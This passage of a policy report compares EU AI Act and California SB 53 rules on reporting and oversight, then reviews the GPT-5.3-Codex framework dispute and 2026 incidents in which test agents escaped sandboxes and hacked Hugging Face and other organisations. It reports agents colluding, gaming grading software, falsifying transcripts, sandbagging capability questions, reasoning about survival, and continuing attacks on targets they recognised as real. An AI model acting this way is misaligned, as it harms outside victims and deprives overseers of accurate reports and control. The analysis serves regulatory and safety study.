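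The European list is still broader than California's in most respects. A developer may have to report serious damage to another company's servers even if nobody is hurt and the loss is far below $1 billion. California is stricter about deception. If the biology model had failed its test on purpose, the developer might have had to report this to Cal OES before anyone was harmed. In the EU, the deliberate failure would not count as a serious incident unless it led to harm, although it would probably require an updated Model Report.

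An ordinary software fault that produces a wrong score is not a serious incident either. But if somebody later used the model's advice to make a poison and a victim died, the developer would have to make a first report within ten days of learning of the model's involvement. Its later reports would have to analyse the root cause, including any failure of safeguards. A proper analysis of why the safeguards were so weak would lead back to the faulty test, but only after someone had died.

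### Protection for staff who report

Signatories to the Code also promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code lists signs of one: staff can challenge decisions about risk, staff say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and managers act on internal reports. Two other signs are that the company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year, for example by publishing it, and that it does not retaliate against anyone who tells the authorities about systemic risks and reasonably believes what they report.

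Non-retaliation is only one of these signs, so a fired tester could not sue a company merely for lacking it. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers stronger protection and has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Member states put it into effect through their own laws. The Directive protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and they can report to the authorities without telling the company first. In a dispute over retaliation, the employer must prove that it acted on other grounds.

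SB 53 might not protect the engineer who notices the cut-off answers two days before launch, but the Directive would help, because it covers reasonable suspicions about violations that are very likely to occur as well as those that have already happened. Article 55 requires state-of-the-art evaluation, so an engineer whose manager insists on using a test they both know is broken could reasonably suspect a violation before the release.

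The Directive also protects outside testing firms better than SB 53 does. It covers companies connected with a whistleblower through work, and its examples of retaliation include cancelling a contract for services. A developer that dropped a testing firm because one of the firm's staff had reported a flaw could therefore face a claim under the Directive but not under SB 53. A firm that failed to win its next contract would find retaliation harder to show.

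People who speak to newspapers also have some protection in the EU, unlike in California or New York. The Directive covers public disclosure if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within the set period, usually three months, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. The OpenAI staff who described rushed tests in 2024 would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that their information was true and concerned a violation of the AI Act, but not proof of a violation. They would also normally have had to go to the authorities first, and those who expected the model to pass could hardly have claimed an imminent danger.

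In November 2025, the AI Office opened an online tool that lets whistleblowers report suspected violations anonymously in any official EU language. Officials can send follow-up questions without learning the whistleblower's identity. For about the first eight months, the Directive did not cover reports about the AI Act as such, so an anonymous report was the safer choice.

Location limits all of these measures, as it limits New York's law. Testers in California can send the AI Office a tip, but their legal protection would come mainly from California's laws, which legislators did not write with foreign regulators in mind.

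### The Commission's powers and first steps

Until August 2026, the Commission depended on developers to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while Anthropic had not granted access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings.

Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand documents and fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An implementing regulation in force since 10 August covers how developers must provide access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing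 Act*. The AI Office could therefore rerun the biology test, which no official has a clear right to do under SB 53.

Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales, or €15 million if that is higher. For a company with sales of $20 billion, 3% is $600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. One set asked developers of advanced models about security, independent external evaluation and monitoring after release. A second set asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Lisbon on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that the AI Office was studying the answers, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações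 da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

The Commission then turned to the agents that broke out of their test environments over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* but could not verify. Virkkunen said the Commission had sent both companies more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) noted that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

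Towards the end of 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. There is no public sign yet that the Commission has fined a developer under these rules or run its own evaluation of a model.

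The companies might defend themselves by citing the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official conceded that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's sources offered another theory, that the escapes revealed a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

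That dispute matters less when the wrong score is in the Model Report of a released model. In the biology example, the developer relied on the test to put the model on the market, so it could hardly claim that the risk assessment was still only research. The exemption could matter more if a company made the same mistake with a model it used only internally.

### Confidential reports and public knowledge

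The AI Office receives the full framework and the full Model Report. A developer may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Incident reports also go to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The AI Act requires officials to protect the confidential information in them.

The public receives much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A Model Report's summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but the developer can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the safeguards. The developer does not have to publish its transcripts, scoring methods or incident reports. It also does not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer.

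In the biology example, the developer would send the AI Office a corrected report with a log of changes. There is a good argument that it must also correct its public summary, since companies that build products on the model may have chosen their own safeguards based on the old result. But the developer might satisfy the Code with a sentence saying that it strengthened its biology safeguards after further testing. That sentence would be true, but readers could still believe the 30% figure, which might remain in the public report that SB 53 required.

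Confidentiality has advantages. Random samples of a model's answers about biological weapons would help an official find a fault in an evaluation, but a developer shouldn't publish them. A company may also describe a mistake more frankly if its competitors and customers won't read about it. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the summer's hacking incidents before these became public. Reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which compares this principle with the EU's rules on data breaches, questions whether it will hold in practice.

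So far, however, confidential reporting has not given the Commission a full account. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported Virkkunen's acknowledgement that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. Public reports would not necessarily be more complete, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. This suggests that regulators need outsiders who can find incidents for themselves.

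The Commission has publicly confirmed the subject of only one incident report, which concerned DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four researchers found that thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems had used the wiki as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July 2026. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026), the Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident but declined to say when. Outsiders therefore know from the researchers what the agents did, but cannot tell whether OpenAI reported it promptly or only after others had found it.

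The Code gives some outside researchers a way to check models. After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable versions, including the one with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This partly answers the complaint in the California Report that researchers risk losing access or being sued. An evaluator who scored the biology model at 57% could publish that figure, though the developer's transcripts would remain confidential.

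The EU's panel of independent scientists is another check. It can vote to alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and the alert may lead to requests for documents or an evaluation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. But the panel's members sign confidentiality declarations, according to the European Commission. They may therefore be unable to warn the public about an error they find in a Model Report.

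In an open letter that Uuk summarised in November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Hiring more staff would help the AI Office find errors, but would not by itself ensure that the public learns about them.

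A rule could keep the transcripts and methods confidential but require developers to disclose that a score was wrong and publish the corrected result. Some developers might then be slower to rerun old tests. The Code already discourages reruns somewhat, because a developer that gets a bad result must bear the expense of repeating its risk assessment. A public correction would also embarrass the developer.

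## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, accused OpenAI of breaking the new law. This was the first public allegation that a developer had failed to follow its own framework under SB 53. The group could make it without a leak by comparing two documents OpenAI had published, its Preparedness Framework and the model's system card.

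OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's hacking tests. OpenAI considers such results necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so it claimed only that it could not rule the level out. It announced that it was "activating the associated safeguards" and did not argue that a precautionary rating carries lighter duties.

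### Two readings of one clause

The dispute is about misalignment, which means a model working against its developer's intentions. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with High cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project read this requirement literally. It argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had High cybersecurity risk and therefore needed the safeguards, which OpenAI did not appear to have.

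OpenAI had answered in advance, in a note near the end of the card. It had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could seem to require safeguards for "any internal deployment classified as High capability in cybersecurity". It had meant to require them when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

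OpenAI's reading makes sense as policy, because a model that tried to copy itself off the company's servers would need both hacking skill and the ability to pursue the theft for a long time without help. The wording supports that reading less well, since OpenAI itself accepts that it could give the opposite impression. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The analysts Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler agreed with him, according to Gallagher's Midas Project article, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

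Sincerity would not be a complete defence for OpenAI. SB 53 excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. In court, OpenAI's reading of its framework would have to be correct. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to read an unclear framework.

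OpenAI also had time to fix the wording. It predicted in the November 2025 system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that its models would soon cross the High cybersecurity threshold. It could have amended the framework, as SB 53 allows, but it called its note a clarification and left the amendment to future versions. Calling the note a change would have meant conceding that the old wording required safeguards for a model its staff were already using.

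### An ability without a good test

About five months before the release, OpenAI had begun monitoring the models its staff used, but the system reviewed a model's actions only after they had happened. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that such monitoring does not prevent harm and would not adequately safeguard against the risks of internal deployment. Its defence therefore depended on the claim that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

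The published evidence for that claim is thin. OpenAI wrote that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding for long-range autonomy" and had relied on proxies, or tests of related abilities. It named one, TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks by typing commands into a computer. It didn't publish the model's score or the score that would have caused concern. A spokesperson told Nolan that the proxies had shown no long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

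Other results in the card give mixed evidence. OpenAI has 15 simulated scenarios in which a model must attack a computer network from start to finish. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12, while GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8. OpenAI took the results as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy", though it counted a scenario as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

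The model did less well in tests by the security firm Irregular. It solved none of the challenges in Irregular's CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages. In Irregular's other challenges, testers had to restart the model when it stopped early, often because it had given up or asked for hints against instructions. An outsider could reasonably conclude from all this that the model had some long-range autonomy, but could not tell how much or whether it was enough to matter.

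OpenAI also applied different standards of proof to the two abilities. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but for autonomy it relied on having no evidence yet that the model had the ability. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to both, it would have needed either a much better autonomy test or the safeguards.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model rarely deceived its developers or users but sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities. In some cases the model reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's argument about autonomy relied mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage may weaken safety arguments of this kind.

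On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its promise however autonomous the model was. If OpenAI's reading is right, the real flaw was the weak autonomy test, because the company had made a safeguard depend on an ability that it could not measure well. The measurement problem seems more serious for safety, since clearer wording in the framework would not solve it. SB 53 does little about it, because the statute sets no standard for such assessments and OpenAI disclosed the weakness.

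### What outsiders could and could not check

Publication worked well here, up to a point. Outsiders found the discrepancy within days of the release, and OpenAI had to defend its interpretation in public. SB 53 was only partly responsible, because OpenAI was publishing its framework and system cards before the law required either. The law allowed critics to allege that OpenAI had acted illegally as well as broken a promise. Its ban on misleading statements about compliance may also have encouraged OpenAI to include the note, since a system card that announced the "associated safeguards" without the note would have been much harder to defend.

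Anyone with the two documents could assess the argument over the wording, but checking the claim about autonomy would have required the proxy scores and the Safety Advisory Group's reasoning. The Midas Project could only point out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That made OpenAI's claim look doubtful but did not show what the company's own tests had found.

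An employee who had seen the scores could have reported them to the Attorney General. Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause, which a plain reading of the framework would probably have given the employee. The EU's AI Office might also have been able to obtain the results under the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who alone can sue under SB 53, has announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex. In February his office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September as part of an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach and other cybersecurity incidents. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), added that the state was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California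 laws more broadly.

Bonta's lawsuit of 16 November, which arose from the Hugging Face breach, seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The penalty for one violation of SB 53 could be up to 400 times as large, but the older laws also let Bonta ask for court orders and the surrender of profits. Because the complaint also accuses OpenAI of ignoring its own policies, a court may have to interpret the Preparedness Framework. For now, OpenAI's reading of the February clause stands because nobody with the power to challenge it in court has done so.

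### The argument over "Critical" in July

The Hugging Face breach in July reopened the dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought the models involved had reached Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

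A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in two ways:

- by independently finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems;
- by devising and carrying out an entirely new attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought that on a plain reading of the framework the models had crossed its threshold, because they had operated independently for a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he thought OpenAI might dispute this, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI could also question whether the attack was entirely new or whether Hugging Face was well defended.

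OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models met the standard, and said it would publish a technical report after a review. It later placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level. Outsiders could not force an earlier answer about the models in the July breach.

Johnston also returned to the misalignment safeguards, asking "where are the safeguards now." OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. OpenAI's February defence looks much weaker here, because the models seem to have had the autonomy that the company considered necessary.

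OpenAI could still reply that hundreds of agents working together for two and a half days do not show that one agent could work alone for that long. It could also argue, probably more convincingly, that the safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment and not to tests. But under that reading, a model would have weaker safeguards during a dangerous test than in everyday office use.

### Do binding frameworks become vague?

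The February dispute gave every developer a reason to make less precise promises. OpenAI faced a possible penalty because its framework appeared to require a specific safeguard at a specific rating. If it had promised only "appropriate" safeguards for internal use, the Midas Project would have had little to compare with the system card.

Gallagher describes two cases that show the difference. In August 2025, before SB 53, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model, but anyone could see that the score was above the limit.

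In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, and later that it had run additional ones. The increase looks material, but because the promise sets no numerical threshold, Google had much more room to argue that it wasn't.

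Anthropic's case is the most direct evidence that a legal duty can lead to a vaguer framework. Its detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to add specified safeguards when a model reached certain capabilities, or else to pause. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the new framework as much thinner, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, so it was not simply hostile to regulation and may just have wanted to keep its more ambitious promises free of legal risk.

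Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which in February 2026 dropped the commitment to pause, is weaker evidence. Anthropic was already using the other document to comply with SB 53, and the reasons it gave for the change concerned competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, said the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024, more than a year before SB 53 became law, that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

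Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a reason that relates more directly to faulty tests. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding those capabilities could force Anthropic to slow down while its competitors continued. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments under this pressure. Still, a strict promise gives a developer a reason to prefer low scores, and without a reliable test, the developer can more easily persuade itself that a model lacks the capabilities in question.

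OpenAI's revisions suggest something similar, though the evidence is incomplete. The amendment it promised in February would make the Preparedness Framework clearer and narrower, because High cyber capability alone would no longer require the misalignment safeguards. If California can enforce only the separate governance framework that OpenAI published in May, a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework may not be binding. This might explain why Nolan called the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July, after describing its commitments as legally binding in February. OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework in August, after the Hugging Face breach.

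Dean Ball, a policy analyst, considers SB 53's flexibility a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards. The autonomy problem partly supports his view, since OpenAI had no robust test in February 2026 and a legislator writing in 2025 probably wouldn't have produced a better one. But a law could let the developer choose the test and still require it to publish the score, the threshold and its reasons for trusting the result. New York's requirement to describe these matters "in detail" may move developers some way towards such disclosure from January 2027.

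## Test agents that broke into outside systems in 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers discovered that agents they were testing or training had got into other organisations' computer systems. In these cases, the test environment was unsafe and monitoring failed to catch the problem in time. The most serious case was OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July. California's emergency office concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the breach, so the public knows about it mainly from Hugging Face and from what OpenAI chose to publish.

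### How OpenAI missed the breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models find and exploit software flaws. To measure the models' full ability, the company had turned off the filters that normally block hacking and relied on a sandbox to keep the agents off the internet. The agents escaped and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for legislators, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions over five days.

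In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI says the agents reached a limited amount of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy, also took part.

OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company's own chronology includes three:

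- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and saw cases of agents reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run did not need to stop.
- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They closed the routes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

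The decision of 27 June is the easiest to understand, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, and strange activity can look like a sign that the test is working. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. The leaders who handled the July incident did not realise that agents had been messaging one another, although colleagues had seen this six weeks earlier. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

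Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, stopped it, and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security alert at OpenAI led staff to investigate test agents again, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had left behind. When they warned Hugging Face, it had already cancelled two of the credentials while responding to the attack. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this exchange was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI went public on 21 July.

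In his lawsuit, Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. OpenAI says that its own alert started the investigation and that its staff approached Hugging Face with the evidence. But the alert concerned new activity inside OpenAI's network on 19 July. OpenAI describes no alert that revealed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening.

### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and elsewhere

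OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. The earliest incidents dated from April. The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. Anthropic began searching on 23 July, found suspicious transcripts the same day, and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

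In these cases the agents did not have to escape, because Irregular, an outside firm that ran the tests with Anthropic, had left the test machines connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between the two companies. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the models treated the real companies they found as part of the exercise. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude released harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

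Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. That fairly describes how the agents got onto the internet, but it describes what some of them did there less well. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a target as real in its written reasoning and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility that its target was real, then rejected it. Only the newest of the three models, an internal research version, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic cautions that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

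Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that Meta's systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' live systems, and that Reuters connected OpenAI to agents that took over a German website in May. The website appears to be DseWiki, the software developers' wiki that thousands of agents used as a noticeboard.

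OpenAI's technical report also revealed that on 26 May, agents in a training run used other people's Hugging Face accounts to create material on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July attack.

The table shows how long four of these cases took to become public. The lag runs from the first day of the event to the day the public learned which developer was responsible.

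| Case | Date of event | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public learned | Lag in days | What prompted disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July (the breach); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 10 | The victim's announcement and OpenAI's own investigation |
| Claude agents and three organisations | From April | Anthropic | 24 July | 30 July | 91 to 120 for the earliest | Anthropic's review, after OpenAI's disclosure |
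| OpenAI agents and DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers | Unclear | September | About 120 | A news report |
| OpenAI agents and other people's Hugging Face accounts | 26 May | Unclear; OpenAI staff saw agents online at about that time | Unclear | By 26 August | Up to 92 | OpenAI's investigation of the July breach |

OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced its breach, and journalists had to connect OpenAI to the German website. Anthropic disclosed its intrusions without having received a complaint. The two victims it reached had not noticed the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published. But Anthropic only looked for intrusions because OpenAI had found a problem, and OpenAI's disclosure followed Hugging Face's, so all three announcements trace back to Hugging Face, which had good security staff.

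OpenAI may have made one disclosure without any outside prompting. On 20 July, it described a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. OpenAI had paused the model. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* mentions no victim or journalist who had raised the incident first.

OpenAI also volunteered further details once the Hugging Face breach was public. In a 28 July update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more during other tests. It had found these cases in its own review. By then, however, Hugging Face was also investigating and had come across at least one of the same accounts.

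### What METR and Redwood Research added

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. Three researchers had spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They took no payment, though they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000.

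The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant each to work alone, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that most of the activity was an attempt to learn how the test's grading software worked so that agents could trick it, not an attempt to get the test's solutions, as OpenAI had said in July.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that misrepresented what an agent had done. METR saw only small-scale falsification, and no case in which agents altered the original transcripts afterwards. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They aimed most of their efforts at the marking software.

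The review also found problems with the test itself. Some ExploitGym tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents that began looking for a way to cheat were usually those given these tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, before the incident, none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

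The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without doing the work. They kept going because they expected the marking software to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI's version did not check, so an agent that handed in such an answer would have passed. ExploitGym ran in an unsafe environment, and it could also have credited a model with hacking skill when the model had only found a shortcut. A published percentage would not have revealed either flaw.

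In their review, METR and Redwood agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security failure extended, or how well the company had investigated it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI also restricted the period under review. The period formally ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The researchers did not verify OpenAI's report or see it before publication. Everything the public knows about the warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI.

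OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the researchers' report. The researchers say the report discloses any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also say they did not want to discourage other companies from inviting outside reviewers, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but reviewers who depend on a company's invitation have a reason to be tactful.

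OpenAI became more open as the work went on. It planned to have the researchers in its offices for two days, then invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it contains almost nothing about how OpenAI's staff performed.

### Whether California's law required a report

On 10 August, two committees of the California State Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, testified that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office later told the site that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

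John Lindsay, who represented OpenAI, said he could not give "a categorical legal or policy classification" before the company's investigation was complete, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident plainly do not cover the breach, because they require actual harm. The categories for loss of control and for interference with a model's weights require injury, and the breach injured nobody, although OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense. The third category requires a catastrophic risk to have materialised, and the known damage was nowhere near that level.

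That leaves deception of the developer, which doesn't require harm. An incident must still meet the whole definition, which has an exception for evaluations and requires materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined these requirements in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and thought it far from clear that the breach met them all. They considered deception arguable because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR has since answered much of that question in its report. It found that hundreds of agents worked together on ways to cheat, and that some falsified entries in the transcripts OpenAI would use to check their work.

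OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that the agents meant to fool its marking software, not the company. The statute refers to deception "against the frontier developer", and the software belonged to the developer. A false entry in a transcript also misleads anyone who reads it, whoever it was meant for. OpenAI has a stronger argument about scale, because the false entries METR found were trial runs that were easy to notice. A court would have to decide whether a trial run counts as using a deceptive technique to subvert monitoring.

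The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not whether agents would falsify their records. Arnold and Llerena also doubt that the exception applies. OpenAI could argue that a test of getting past security controls is designed to elicit exactly this behaviour, but the models were meant to attack a practice target, not OpenAI's own monitoring. The exception does not cover the events of May, because those agents were in training runs, not an evaluation.

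Catastrophic risk is the hardest requirement to meet, and Arnold and Llerena think the breach probably doesn't meet it, because most improvements in a model's abilities increase the potential for harm and an intrusion with limited damage falls far short of mass injury. There is also a reasonable case that the breach does qualify. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the catastrophic risks covered by SB 53 include serious cyberattacks that an AI system carries out autonomously and an AI system's evasion of human control. Hundreds of agents had just attacked another company without anyone telling them to, and OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

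The statute, however, requires that the model deceive its developer *in a manner* that demonstrates the increased risk. The attack on Hugging Face showed how dangerous the agents could be, but it did not depend much on the falsified transcripts. Those were deceptive, but they were small trials that did little damage. OpenAI could therefore argue that the danger and the deception came from different parts of the episode. The state could answer that both were part of one campaign to beat the test, and that this campaign led to the attack.

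Cal OES's conclusion was reasonable on 10 August, when little evidence of deception was public. The findings METR published 16 days later make the case against that conclusion much stronger, though the case for it is probably still better. The office does not appear to have revisited its conclusion.

Several official and press accounts left out the deception category. The background paper for the hearing lists only incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and KQED's summary is similar. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that a loss of control would have to be capable of killing or seriously injuring 50 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The loss-of-control category actually requires only one injury, and the deception category doesn't require any. If legislators and journalists misread the list, some developers'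 staff may too.

Arnold and Llerena make a more basic criticism. The law requires a report only if an incident involved deception or revealed a greater risk, but somebody has to investigate the incident to find that out. The Hugging Face case supports their criticism. Three outside researchers needed more than a thousand transcripts to establish what the agents had tried to hide, and by then OpenAI had published its own account.

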